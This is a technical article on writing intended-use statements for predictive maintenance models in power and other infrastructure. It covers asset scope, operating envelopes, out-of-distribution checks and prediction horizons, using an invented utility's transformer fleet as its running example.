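# Intended-use statements and decision boundaries for advisory AI in critical infrastructure

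## What an intended-use statement is

An intended-use statement is the document that fixes what a predictive model is for, where and when people may use it, who those people are, and which uses its owner rules out. A predictive model is software that estimates a future or hidden state, such as the chance that a machine fails within 30 days. Machinery standards have defined "intended use" since at least 1991, and medical regulators expect manufacturers of software to put theirs in writing. Operators of power, water, gas and transport networks now use predictive models as well, and they face a familiar difficulty: a model that is good enough for one decision can be a bad basis for the next. The limit between what the model's output may decide or inform and what it may not is the decision boundary. (Statisticians use that phrase for a numerical cut-off. The cut-off above which a model raises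 an alert goes by the name of alert threshold here.)

### How infrastructure runs, and where the models sit

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, lists industrial control systems, building automation and transportation systems as examples, and notes that all critical infrastructures contain OT.

The equipment forms layers. At the bottom, sensors measure temperature, pressure, voltage or flow, and actuators move valves and breakers. Local controllers, which are small, rugged industrial computers, read the sensors and adjust the actuators without human input. In the control room, operators watch the whole process on screens and can send commands, such as opening a breaker at a substation 50 kilometres away. Above that, a site-wide layer stores years of measurements in a database called a historian,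 and the company's ordinary business computers sit on top. The usual way to describe these layers is the Purdue Model, which numbers them from 0 (sensors and actuators) to 5 (business networks).

Protection systems perform safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there when something goes wrong. A large transformer has relays that compare the current going in with the current coming out and trip the breakers in a fraction of a second when the two do not match. Process plants have safety instrumented systems, which LMU's course notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), list as the equipment for emergency shutdown. Engineers try to give protection systems their own sensors and logic, so that a faulty controller or a mistake in the control room does not disable them too.

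The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies match types of AI to levels of the Purdue model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, among the business systems. Predictive maintenance belongs at level 3, where a model reads the historian's data and estimates which equipment needs attention. The model is part of an advisory system if its output reaches the equipment only through a person who can judge and refuse it. But some newer controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing load. Such a model is part of a control system if it changes the equipment's state without a person's decision on that change.

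A hypothetical utility has 400 large power transformers, about 4 of which fail each year. Once a month, a predictive model checks every transformer's records and flags the transformers likely to fail within 30 days. The utility's maintenance planners receive the flags, and the protection relays on each transformer work without the model.

### The five elements

A full statement for such a model has five elements.

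1. Asset scope is the equipment, components and failure types for which the model's output is valid. In the invented utility it might cover slow decay of the insulation in the 400 transformers and leave out lightning damage, which gives no warning in the records.
2. The operating envelope is the range of operating conditions and data quality within which the model's tested performance holds. A transformer whose temperature sensor stopped reporting last week may be outside it.
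3. The prediction horizon is the future period to which a prediction refers, in this case 30 days.
4. Decisions supported are the choices that people may base on the output, such as bringing an oil test forward.
5. Prohibited actions are the things nobody may do on the strength of the output, such as cancelling a scheduled inspection because the model raised no flag.

The elements constrain each other. A 30-day horizon suits a decision that takes a week to carry out, but not one that takes a year. If the asset scope is wide but the envelope is narrow, the output may be usable for only a few units in any given month. It is therefore risky for different departments to write the elements separately and then combine them.

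*Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a short position from KAN, a German body concerned with safety standards, explains that a machine's manufacturer indicates its purpose and the risk analysis starts from there. A utility cannot leave the whole intended-use statement to its supplier. The supplier can draft the first three elements, because it knows which equipment and conditions it tested. The utility's own engineers are better placed to draft the last two, because the utility knows which inspections its planners would be tempted to drop. Whoever is responsible for the condition and safety of the equipment should approve the statement, because a prohibition constrains budgets and crews that the model's developers do not control.

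CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a governance structure that includes senior leadership, OT and IT specialists, cybersecurity teams and vendors. They want clear roles for data owners, model developers and end users, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. A wider group relies on the finished statement, including the planner with this month's list, the crew the planner sends out, the operator who hears that a unit is "on the list" and wonders whether to reduce its load, and eventually an auditor or accident investigator.

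### Four documents that resemble it

Suppliers and utilities write other documents about the same model, and these are easy to confuse with one another. The sample lines in this table are invented and all concern the transformer model.

| Document | Content | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | Permitted and prohibited uses | "Planners may bring an oil test forward because of a flag. Nobody may postpone one for lack of a flag." |
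| Technical specification | How the software works and what it needs | "The model reads hourly oil temperature and load and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each unit." |
| Model card | Summary of how developers built and tested the model | "Evaluation data: records withheld from training. Detection rates follow for each manufacturer." |
| Safety case | Argument, with evidence, that a use is acceptably safe | "A missed failure does not disable protection, because the relays take no input from the model; see the trip tests." |
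| Liability disclaimer | Who bears the loss if something goes wrong | "The supplier accepts no liability for decisions that customers base on the output." |

*Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), from the British medicines regulator MHRA, requires detailed evidence and rationales behind every statement, but has manufacturers document them elsewhere so that the statement stays short. This separation is also useful in a utility, because a planner can check one page before acting on a flag but will not read a validation report to find out whether the intended use covers a particular transformer.

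A disclaimer is the document most easily mistaken for an intended-use statement, because it often describes the software as advisory. Nozomi Networks' *Responsible AI Disclaimer* (2025), from a company that sells security monitoring for industrial networks, describes its AI services as "decision-support tools, not autonomous systems". It requires customers to review the outputs and make all final operational or business decisions. This gives customers some idea of how staff are meant to use the software, but it does not identify any decision for which the output is good enough, or any condition under which staff should disregard it. A utility could comply fully and still cancel an inspection because the software raised no alert, provided that a person signed the cancellation.

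### Where the idea comes from

The basic concepts come from machinery safety. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1992), a reissue of a European standard from the year before, defined intended use as the use for which a machine is suited according to the manufacturer's information, or the use "deemed usual according to its design, construction and function". Designers also had to allow for foreseeable misuse, which the standard lists as ordinary carelessness, reflex reactions when something malfunctions, and people taking the "line of least resistance" in carrying out a task. The list does not include deliberate misuse.

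ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the standard known as ISO 12100, defines intended use more narrowly, as use in accordance with the instructions. It separately defines foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The designer follows five steps: determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse; identify hazards; estimate the risk of each; evaluate whether that risk needs reducing; and, if so, reduce it. The limits come first because a designer cannot list a machine's hazards before settling what people will do with it. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery* (2025) still has designers examine foreseeable misuse when they look for hazards.

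Predictive models differ from machines in one respect that makes the written statement more important. A machine's shape limits its use to some extent, and few people will mistake a bench saw for a drill. But a list of risk scores looks equally suited to ordering inspections, cutting the inspection budget or deciding how hard to load a transformer in a heatwave, so the 1992 test of what is "usual according to its design" would give little guidance. The idea of the line of least resistance still applies to models, for example when a planner with too few crews skips the units without a flag.

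*Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), lists seven key elements of an intended-use statement: the medical purpose, the disease or condition, the patient population, the users, the environment, the contraindications, and the software's function. The function includes the inputs, the outputs and their place in the clinical workflow. An appendix provides a template paragraph in which manufacturers can fill in each element. A utility could use most of the template by replacing "patient" with "asset" and "disease" with "failure type", and contraindications correspond roughly to conditions outside the envelope. The utility would have to add a blank for the prediction horizon. IMDRF also observes that two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use are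 distinct devices. The same holds for a model for power transformers that one utility uses to bring inspections forward and another uses to space them out.

An intended-use statement should be detailed enough to test, as MHRA shows with a fictional product that detects diabetic eye disease. In the manufacturer's first draft, the product monitors disease progression in "patients with diabetes" and alerts users when a referral is due. But the draft does not identify the users, and the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. In the corrected version, trained optometrists use the software to help identify stage 1 disease in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes, on named scanners running named software versions, with at least 97% sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it catches) and 88% specificity (the share of healthy eyes it clears). Every added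 phrase gives a tester something to check, in line with MHRA's rule of thumb that a purpose no trial could test is probably the wrong one.

If a manufacturer does not fully specify the population, MHRA also assumes the largest possible one and expects evidence for all of it. In a second example, a manufacturer wants general practitioners to use its gall bladder software on adults aged 18 to 70. Its test data come from one specialist centre with one type of scanner, and the patients were aged 43 to 79, more than 80% of them women. The manufacturer has to narrow the age range to 45 to 75 and run a new study with general practitioners, and authorisation comes two years late.

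Machine-learning researchers developed a similar but much less binding kind of statement. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one or two pages. Its intended-use section has three headings: primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. They took the third from warning labels on food and toys and from the disclaimers in electronics datasheets, and one of their examples reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Developers may define the uses as broadly or narrowly as they like, with no penalty for a broad definition. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has the same three headings.

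*Building Trust* (2024) objects that such a section covers who uses a model and for what, but not how. For a utility, that omission is most of the problem, because naming "maintenance planners" as the users and "predicting transformer failure" as the purpose doesn't establish whether a planner may cancel an inspection. The paper's remedy includes a scope entry for known issues that the producer has no intent or ability to resolve. This is honest information that a buyer would want, but it also makes the card somewhat more like a disclaimer, because it establishes which complaints the producer will consider and leaves the buyer to work out which uses are safe.

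### What the generator case leaves out

The 2025 guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC contains a worked example that is close to the transformer model and a good test of the five elements. An organisation is considering AI for predictive maintenance of an industrial generator, with the goal of detecting potential failures 30 days in advance. The stakeholders are the operations team that schedules maintenance, the people who do the repairs, and the equipment's owners. Success means 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. There are requirements for data protection and network load, and erroneous alarms must be rare. The only risk listed is that a badly performing system causes equipment to be replaced too early.

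This feasibility assessment was not offered as an intended-use statement. Its gaps matter because a project team could easily keep a page like it as the only record of what the model is for.

The asset scope is only "an industrial generator", with no type, components or failure modes. The case requires access to historical data but defines no operating envelope, so a reader cannot tell whether the output is still valid for a standby machine that runs ten hours a year, or for one that has just been overhauled. The horizon is only partly defined, because "30 days in advance" could mean a warning at least 30 days before the failure or a warning that the failure will come at some point in the next 30 days. The operations team evidently schedules something, but the case leaves open whether a flag should lead to an inspection, an order for parts or a new generator. The case lists no prohibited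 actions, and none of the listed stakeholders is responsible for approving the use.

The example's most serious gap is that it lists only one risk, premature replacement, which is the result of a false alarm. It omits the opposite error, where a generator fails after the model gave no warning, although that error is more likely to hurt somebody or cut off supply. Elsewhere in the same guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and they tell owners to understand the expected rates of both false positives and false negatives, but the example includes neither point.

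The success metrics make the omission worse. An operator could cut maintenance costs by 15% by inspecting less, and could make erroneous alarms rare by raising the alert threshold, which would miss more real failures. The requirement of "reliable predictive failure detection" discourages both but has no numerical target. A missed failure would show up as downtime only after it happened, and a single generator may run for years before that occurs.

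Two sentences would fix much of this: "The operations team may schedule an inspection because of a flag, but may not replace a generator on a flag alone. Nobody may postpone an inspection because the model has raised no flag." The first addresses the risk that the case lists, premature replacement, which a flag can cause only if someone replaces a generator without inspecting it. The second addresses the risk that the case omits.

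## Which assets and which conditions the model covers

The generator case left its equipment and operating conditions largely undefined. This matters because a model returns a score for any record in the right format, even if no one has tested it on that kind of equipment or in those conditions. An asset scope defines which equipment the model covers, and an operating envelope defines the conditions. Together they let a planner tell which scores are supported by evidence. The scope changes rarely, usually when the utility buys or scraps equipment. The envelope can exclude a transformer in March and include it again in April because its operating conditions have changed.

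### Naming the assets

A scope clause starts with the unit of prediction, the thing each score describes. A fleet-level model might estimate that 4 of the invented utility's 400 transformers will fail next year. That is enough to decide how many spares to buy, but not which transformer to inspect. A unit-level model scores each transformer. A component-level model scores the windings, the bushings (the insulated terminals where the lines enter the tank) and the tap changer (the switch that adjusts the voltage) separately, so the crew knows which parts to bring. Each finer level needs more data. Four failures a year across five components average less than one per component, too few to test a bushing model properly.

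A make belongs in the scope only if the test data contained units of that make, including some that failed, so the scope may be narrower than the 400 transformers the model scores. If the utility owns 12 transformers from one manufacturer and none has ever failed, nobody has measured whether the model can detect a failure in them. The age range also needs some attention because units get older. If the oldest transformer in the test data was 45 years old, one that is 45 today will leave the scope when it turns 46.

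The list of failure types limits how many failures the model can warn of. If two of the four yearly failures come from lightning, bushings and tap changers, and the model covers only slow decay inside the main tank, even a perfect model would warn of only two failures a year. A planner who believes that it covers "transformer failure" would expect four. The clause should state exclusions explicitly even where the rest of it implies them, because people tend to read a list of covered failures as a list of examples.

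### A replacement unit and an unfamiliar fault

Replacing a failed transformer with one of a new design is a good test of a scope clause. If the old transformer used mineral oil and the new one uses a vegetable-based fluid, the new unit still takes over the old one's position in the network, and quite possibly its identifier in the database, so it gets a score the following month. But its fluid breaks down into a different mix of gases, and the unit has no history of its own. The new unit falls within a clause that covers "power transformers of 110 kV and above", but not within one that lists serial numbers.

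Research on bearings suggests that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it was trained on data from the same individual parts it is tested on. Maintenance crews replace bearings, so Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* that a fair test has to use bearings that were absent from training. Most published tests include recordings of the same bearing in both the training and the test data, and a model can then score well by recognising the bearing. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% in earlier studies that avoided this, but those studies also had fewer bearings to train on, which could itself have lowered accuracy. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set, and accuracy still depended on whether the model had been trained on the same bearings. So a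 supplier's accuracy figure is of little use to the utility unless the supplier tested the model on transformers that were absent from training, and not just on held-back months of data from the same transformers.

How far the new design is from the old ones also matters. *FLOATBench* (2026), a benchmark for metal fatigue in the towers of floating wind turbines, includes a reference tower and two redesigns. A model trains on two of the towers and predicts fatigue in the third. When the training data included the reference tower, the best model's relative error was 0.067 on one redesign and 0.098 on the other. The error was 0.423 when the reference tower was the unseen design, and the model predicted too little fatigue, which is the dangerous direction. The reference tower had the most distinctive shape and the widest spread of damage, so its data covered the redesigns but not the other way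 round. By the same reasoning, a transformer whose voltage, cooling and fluid lie between those of tested designs is a better candidate for early admission than one that lies beyond them.

In the second case the equipment is familiar but the fault is not. Laboratories diagnose transformers from the gases dissolved in their oil. Mahmoodiyan and Abbasi (2025), in *Feature-Weighted MMD-CORAL for Domain Adaptation in Power Transformer Fault Diagnosis*, trained a model to sort oil samples into five fault types: partial discharge, low-energy and high-energy discharge, and two grades of overheating. A sample from a transformer with a sixth kind of fault still gets one of these five labels, because the model has no other output. Conventional gas analysis can also misjudge different defects that produce the same gases, according to *Power Transformer Health Index and Life Span Assessment* (2025).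 If a model returns a single risk score and the unfamiliar fault leaves no trace in the tank's oil, as is the case with some bushing faults, the score stays low and the planner gets no warning.

General warnings seem more reliable than specific diagnoses in unfamiliar conditions. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) tested a model on machines running at speeds outside its training data. In one of the worst cases, the model identified the right fault 62.92% of the time but distinguished healthy machines from faulty ones with 79.64% accuracy. In *EvEMTBench*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) compared models on four simulated power grids of 20 to 345 kV. On a grid absent from training, the models were substantially better at detecting a fault than at locating it. A flag caused by an unlisted fault may well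 justify an inspection, even if the accompanying diagnosis is wrong. The scope clause should state plainly that the absence of a flag is no evidence about unlisted faults.

### How much accuracy models lose at new sites

A supplier has often trained its model on another utility's equipment. The most useful measurement of the resulting loss of accuracy comes from real data on power cuts. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, used weather records to predict how many customers would lose power in each county of the US East Coast on a given day. From data covering 2018 to 2023, they kept the 28 dates on which at least 40 counties had abnormally many outages.

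They then tested the same type of model in three ways. For the random split, they trained on 80% of the records and tested on the other 20%, so the training data usually contained counties neighbouring the test counties on the same stormy day. In the second test they held back a whole state at a time, and in the third they held back a whole event at a time. The table gives the average error. In some runs, they replaced the ordinary weather variables with "pre-trained features", which are the outputs of Prithvi WxC, a large weather model from NASA and IBM.

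| Test data | Customers, weather variables | Customers, pre-trained features | Share of customers, weather variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of records | 1,807 | 1,720 | 6.0 points |
| A state absent from training | 2,186 | 2,530 | 6.1 points |
| An event absent from training | 2,766 | 3,347 | 7.8 points |

With ordinary weather variables, the error, measured in customers, was 21% higher in new states and 53% higher in new events than on the random split. The pre-trained features gave the lowest error on the random split but the highest on both of these more realistic tests, so a utility that compared suppliers on random-split figures would have bought the wrong model.

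The last column shows that a model predicting the share of customers without power, rather than the number, lost almost no accuracy on average in new states. The number depends heavily on how many people live in a county, which a model cannot learn for places outside its training data. Results for the share still varied a lot between states, and its error also rose for new events.

Essus and colleagues also compared their models with a null model that predicts the same average for every county. On unseen events, none of the models meaningfully beat the null model at predicting the number of customers, and they did so consistently at predicting the share only for hurricanes. The comparison slightly favors the null model, because it uses the average of the test data, which no forecaster has in advance. The rise from 1,807 to 2,766 does not depend on this comparison. The study relied on public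 data, and a utility with detailed records of its own network may do better within its territory.

An overall score can hide a change in the kinds of errors a model makes when it is moved to another asset. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) simulated a 110 kV network with eight relays. They trained a small neural network to detect faults from the voltage and current at one relay, tested it at the other seven, and repeated this for every relay. The F1 score, a common summary that combines missed faults and false alarms, was 0.730 at the relay used for training and 0.734 at the others. But false alarms rose from 8.8% to 34.1% of fault-free moments, while missed faults fell from 39.9% to 31.8%.

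Much of the loss depended on where the network was trained and where it was tested. Networks trained at the middle group of relays, Bus 2, gave false alarms 67.0% of the time at the two outer groups. Networks trained at the outer groups gave false alarms 36.0% of the time at Bus 2, and the rate within a group was 9.6%. The network was deliberately basic, and Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues warn against applying the size of the loss to other designs. A utility should still ask for separate figures on missed failures and false alarms at each new site, and should not assume that a model that transfers from site A to site B also transfers from B to A.

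The loss also differs between target sites. *UniWind* (2026) forecasts wind farm output a day ahead. On one farm, the average error was 11.96 MW after training on that farm's own data, 14.43 MW after training on other farms, and 20.15 MW after training in other regions. On another farm, the corresponding errors were 6.04, 6.56 and 6.96 MW. Geographic distance is a poor guide to which sites are alike. In *Domain-Adapted Power Curve for Cross-Farm Applications* (2026), methods that relied on it to transfer a model between groups of turbines did 10–13% worse than the best method.

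Some models do remain accurate on new assets. In *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026), seven types of model all stayed above 99% accuracy on turbines and wind farms outside their training data. However, their task was to recognise bad vibration recordings, which probably look much the same on every turbine. The result is therefore stronger evidence for transferring the sensor checks that an envelope needs than for transferring failure predictions.

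Developers can recover some of the lost accuracy by retraining on data from the new site. Mahmoodiyan and Abbasi trained a model on gas samples from Egyptian and Indian utilities, then adapted it to 140 samples from an international database. Ordinary retraining on 70% of the new samples gave 85.7% accuracy, and a method that concentrated on the gases that differed most between the two sets gave 93.6%. They don't report the model's accuracy before retraining, so the size of the original loss is unknown. The retraining used 98 samples with a known fault. The invented utility, with 4 failures a year, would need about 25 years to collect as many, or somewhat less if inspections confirm faults before they cause failures.

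### The operating envelope

Even a transformer that is clearly in scope can have a bad month. The envelope for such a model has five parts:

- Physical ranges are the loads, oil temperatures and gas levels that occurred in the test data.
- Network state is the way the grid around the unit is connected. If a neighbouring transformer is out of service, this one carries part of its load.
- Season matters when the test data cover only part of the year, or only mild years.
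- Sensor health covers missing readings, frozen readings and sensors overdue for calibration.
- Age of data is the time since the last measurement of each kind. Load arrives hourly, but an oil sample may be ten months old.

Engineers of automated vehicles have a similar concept, the operational design domain (ODD). Its standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) repeats, is the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) traces the term to SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A later standard, ISO 34503, separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions the vehicle may encounter. Designers should match the two as closely as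 they can and make sure the system switches off outside the ODD. To check whether it is within the ODD, the vehicle needs the values of the same attributes for its current time and place, which *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) calls the current operational domain.

A utility can adopt the basic method of writing the conditions down, measuring them during use and defining in advance what happens outside them. However, a vehicle that leaves its ODD can activate a fallback or move to what *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) calls a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping. A transformer has to keep supplying the town, so outside the envelope people change how they make decisions about it. The vehicle's conditions are also current, whereas a monthly model works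 from records of very different ages, so the envelope must limit the age of the data.

The equipment's rating cannot substitute for the model's own operating envelope. A transformer's manufacturer may allow oil at 100 °C for a few hours in an emergency, while the training data contain nothing above 88 °C. At 95 °C, the transformer is within its emergency rating, but the model is outside the range of its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that limits on the system do not always match limits on the data. It also observes that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats "in-ODD" and "in-distribution" as separate requirements on an input.

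### Why one limit per variable misleads

The obvious way to write an envelope is a list of ranges, one per variable. Such a list makes errors in both directions.

An envelope that limits each variable to the central 95% of its values in the training data excludes too many ordinary records. If the model uses ten independent variables, the chance that an ordinary record passes all ten limits is 0.95 to the power 10, or about 60%. Each month, around 160 of the 400 transformers would fall outside the envelope with nothing wrong with them. To keep 95% of ordinary records, each range would have to admit about 99.5% of values (0.95 to the power 1/10). Real variables are seldom independent, since load, oil temperature and outdoor temperature tend to rise together, so the share that passes is usually higher than 60%.

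The same dependence also causes the opposite error, in which the list admits combinations that have never occurred. The training data includes oil at 80 °C from hot afternoons at full load and loads of 20% from spring nights, but it may not include the two together. A record that combines them still passes, because each value is allowed. The cause could be a failed cooling pump or a faulty sensor, and nobody knows what score the model will return. An engineer would want to look at that transformer soon, so the record should not be treated as merely unusable.

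Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the parameters and their ranges from the relations among them, such as how a safe landing speed depends on the weather. People can often write down the ranges, but the relations are sometimes almost impossible to define in advance, so the team derives the boundary from recorded data. They tested this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system by removing one region from the recorded flight conditions and checking whether a boundary drawn around the remaining data would wrongly include points from that region. A convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the remaining points, included 54.7% of the points from the removed region. Their boundary, which follows the density of the data, included 4.2%, and 0.55% after they marked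 the region's own points as forbidden.

### How to detect that a record is outside

A low score from the model looks the same whether the transformer is healthy or the record is meaningless, so the score cannot be used to check the record. Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, calls this "silent failure" in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), meaning that a model fails without errors, alerts or detectable anomalies. In *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a study for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) also warn that a scenario outside the training data will not necessarily trigger an alarm. They want people to be able to detect unsafe conditions independently of the system that contains the AI. The checks should therefore run in separate software.

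Range and sensor checks come first because they are simple and anybody can understand the result. For each transformer, the software compares every value with its limits and looks for readings that are missing, frozen or too old. These checks miss unusual combinations of values that are each within their limits, and sensors that drift slowly while staying in range. A planner who looks up the raw reading from a drifting sensor will see the same wrong value that the model used.

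The next check puts all variables on a common scale, so that degrees and megawatts count equally, and measures how far the record lies from the training data. In the method of Christensen and colleagues, each training record contributes an amount that decreases with its distance from the new record, and the total gives the new record a score between 0 and 1. To set the cut-off, they hold back some ordinary records, score them, and choose the value below which an agreed share of them falls. If that share is 5%, about 5% of future ordinary records will fail the check, however many variables there are, provided that future conditions resemble those in the held-back records.

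This second check catches the hot transformer at low load. It also tends to be strict when data are sparse. With a share of 10%, the boundary admitted only 59% of valid test points for the vertical part of the aircraft system and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted conditions. More than 99% of the points it admitted were valid. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the boundary marks where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It also cannot account for anything the records leave out. If the database has no field for fluid type, the replacement transformer may look ordinary, and only the list of serial numbers will exclude it.

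A drift test compares whole groups of records, such as this month's and those in the training data. One common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When Mahmoodiyan and Abbasi compared their two sets of gas samples, the statistic was 0.165 for ethylene, which means that at some ethylene level, the share of samples below that level differed by 16.5 percentage points between the sets. For a variable based on the ratio of ethane to methane, the largest gap was only 4.2 points.

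Drift tests can miss large shifts when there are few records. Against a large training set, 400 records can establish a gap of about 7 points at the usual 5% significance level, but for a make with 12 units the gap has to reach nearly 40 points. The size of a shift is also a poor measure of the harm. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues calculated how far apart the data from each pair of relays lay inside the trained network, and found no consistent relation between this distance and the errors. For fault-free data, larger distances went with slightly fewer false alarms (a correlation of −0.38). A drift alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but the absence of one does not establish that the model still works.

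None of these checks can detect a change in how the records relate to failures, for example when a new maintenance practice removes the early symptoms the model relied on. To detect such a change, somebody has to compare past flags with what crews and laboratories found. With 4 failures a year this takes a long time, so it can't be the only safeguard.

### What the planner should then see

Bureau Veritas asks operators to describe four states, and gives an autonomous ship as its example. In the normal state everything works. In the degraded state one sensor may be offline, and the ship continues on a simplified model with recommendations that may be less reliable. In the fall-back state several sensors have failed or the weather is severe, and the crew returns to manual operation. The contingency state is for when even this has not brought the ship to minimum risk, and calls for an emergency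 shutdown of the machine-learning system. (Bureau Veritas uses "operational envelope" for the description of these states, and puts numerical conditions, such as data from at least 90% of sensor coverage, under the ODD.)

The transformer model needs three responses, which roughly follow the first three departures from normal. A marked output suits small defects, such as a missing outdoor temperature, as long as the supplier has tested the model without that input. The mark should give the reason. If 160 units were marked every month, planners would soon stop reading the marks, which is another reason not to set ten separate limits.

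The model should give no prediction when an essential input is missing or the unit is out of scope. The list must then show the words "no prediction", because a planner would read a blank line as a healthy transformer. The planner still needs a basis for a decision, so the unit must go back to the inspection schedule the utility used before it had a model. If many units lose their predictions in the same month, they probably share a cause, such as a failed data link, and the whole fleet should go back to that schedule. This works only if the utility has kept the schedule and enough people to carry it out.

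### The two clauses

The following clauses are for the invented utility, and their names and limits are also invented. They cover 388 of the 400 transformers and exclude the 12 from the manufacturer whose transformers have no recorded failures.

> **Asset scope.** The model gives one score per transformer for the 388 transformers listed by serial number in the annex, up to 45 years old. It covers slow decay of insulation and overheating inside the main tank. It does not cover bushings, tap changers, lightning, short circuits on connected lines, or damage by people or animals, and the absence of a flag is no evidence about any of these. A replacement unit is out of scope until the asset manager adds its serial number. For a design already in the annex, the manager first needs 12 months of the unit's own records. For a new design, the manager also needs the supplier's results on whole units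 of that design that were not used in training, with missed failures and false alarms shown separately.

> **Operating envelope.** A score is valid if all of the following conditions are met. The load must have stayed between 5% and 110% of the rating, and the oil between −10 °C and 88 °C. The surrounding network must have been in its normal arrangement on at least 25 of the past 30 days. The month's average outdoor temperature must lie within the range for that season in the test data. Load and oil-temperature readings must exist for at least 90% of hours, with none frozen for more than 24 hours. The last oil sample must be less than six months old. The whole record must also pass the distance check, which has a cut-off that excludes 5% of ordinary records. If only the outdoor temperature is missing, the list shows the score marked "reduced data". If any other condition fails, the list shows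 "no prediction" and the reason, and the unit returns to the earlier inspection schedule. An engineer has one week to review each unit that fails the distance check. If more than 60 units show "no prediction" in one month, the earlier schedule applies to the whole fleet until the engineers find the cause.

The distance check alone should exclude about 19 healthy units in a normal month, so a limit of 60 leaves room for ordinary sensor faults. The vegetable-oil replacement shows "no prediction" from its first month in service. The hot transformer at 20% load also shows "no prediction", although each of its readings is in range. An engineer looks at that transformer within a week.

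## How far ahead the model predicts

The operating envelope determines whether this month's score counts. The planner also needs to know how long it counts for, and whether a warning is likely to come early enough for anyone to act on it. The prediction horizon, 30 days for the transformer model, is one of four times that an intended-use statement should keep apart. The other three are:

- The lead time is the time actually left between a warning and the event.
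- The update interval is the time between one set of predictions and the next.
- The period of validity is the time during which people may rely on a prediction.

Suppose the invented utility's model reads data up to 1 March, the planners receive the list on 3 March, and a flagged transformer fails on 12 March. The horizon is 30 days and ends on 31 March, but the lead time is only 9 days. The update interval is a month, so the planners have no valid prediction for any transformer from 1 April until the next list arrives on 3 April. A horizon of 35 days would close this gap.

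In other systems, the horizon is much longer than the update interval. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes two tools that forecast the charge in the grid's batteries and the demand of large flexible loads. Every hour, each tool updates its forecasts for 2 hours ahead, in five-minute steps, and for 24 and 168 hours (one week) ahead, in hourly steps.

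### A 30-day warning and a 21-day repair

Suppose the utility needs 21 days to arrange a repair outage, a planned period with the transformer switched off, because it has to find a crew, obtain parts and route the load through other transformers. The first draft of the horizon clause reads, "The model flags transformers likely to fail within 30 days." A manager could easily conclude that this leaves nine days to spare.

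The lead time must be at least as long as the time needed to decide plus the time needed to act. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) separates these delays for tipping events, in which a system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. An action taken in time can still be too weak to prevent the event. If an action has benefits and no drawbacks, people should take it and don't need a warning system.

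A failure predicted "within 30 days" could happen tomorrow. If failures are spread evenly over the 30 days and the utility needs 21 days to start an outage, (30 − 21) / 30, or 30%, of correctly flagged failures leave enough time. If the list takes two days to arrive and the planners take three days to decide, the utility needs 26 days and the share falls to 13%.

Researchers studying large computers faced the same problem. These computers can save their work just before a predicted fault if the warning comes early enough to finish saving. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) recommends counting any fault with a shorter warning as unpredicted, and lowering the predictor's recall (the share of real faults it catches) accordingly. If the transformer model flags three of the four yearly failures, its recall is 75%. Counting only the 30% of flagged failures with enough warning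 to plan a repair outage, its recall is 75% × 30%, or about 23% of failures, which is less than one a year.

The result depends on how the failures are spread over the 30 days. *Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies* (2012) criticises much published work on prediction for omitting this distribution, and often the lead time as well. An even spread is a reasonable starting point for the transformer model, because the timing of failures does not depend on the date of the list. Even a perfect model, run every 30 days with a 30-day horizon, would flag some failures 29 days ahead and others one day ahead. A real model may give less warning if it detects a fault only in the last days before failure.

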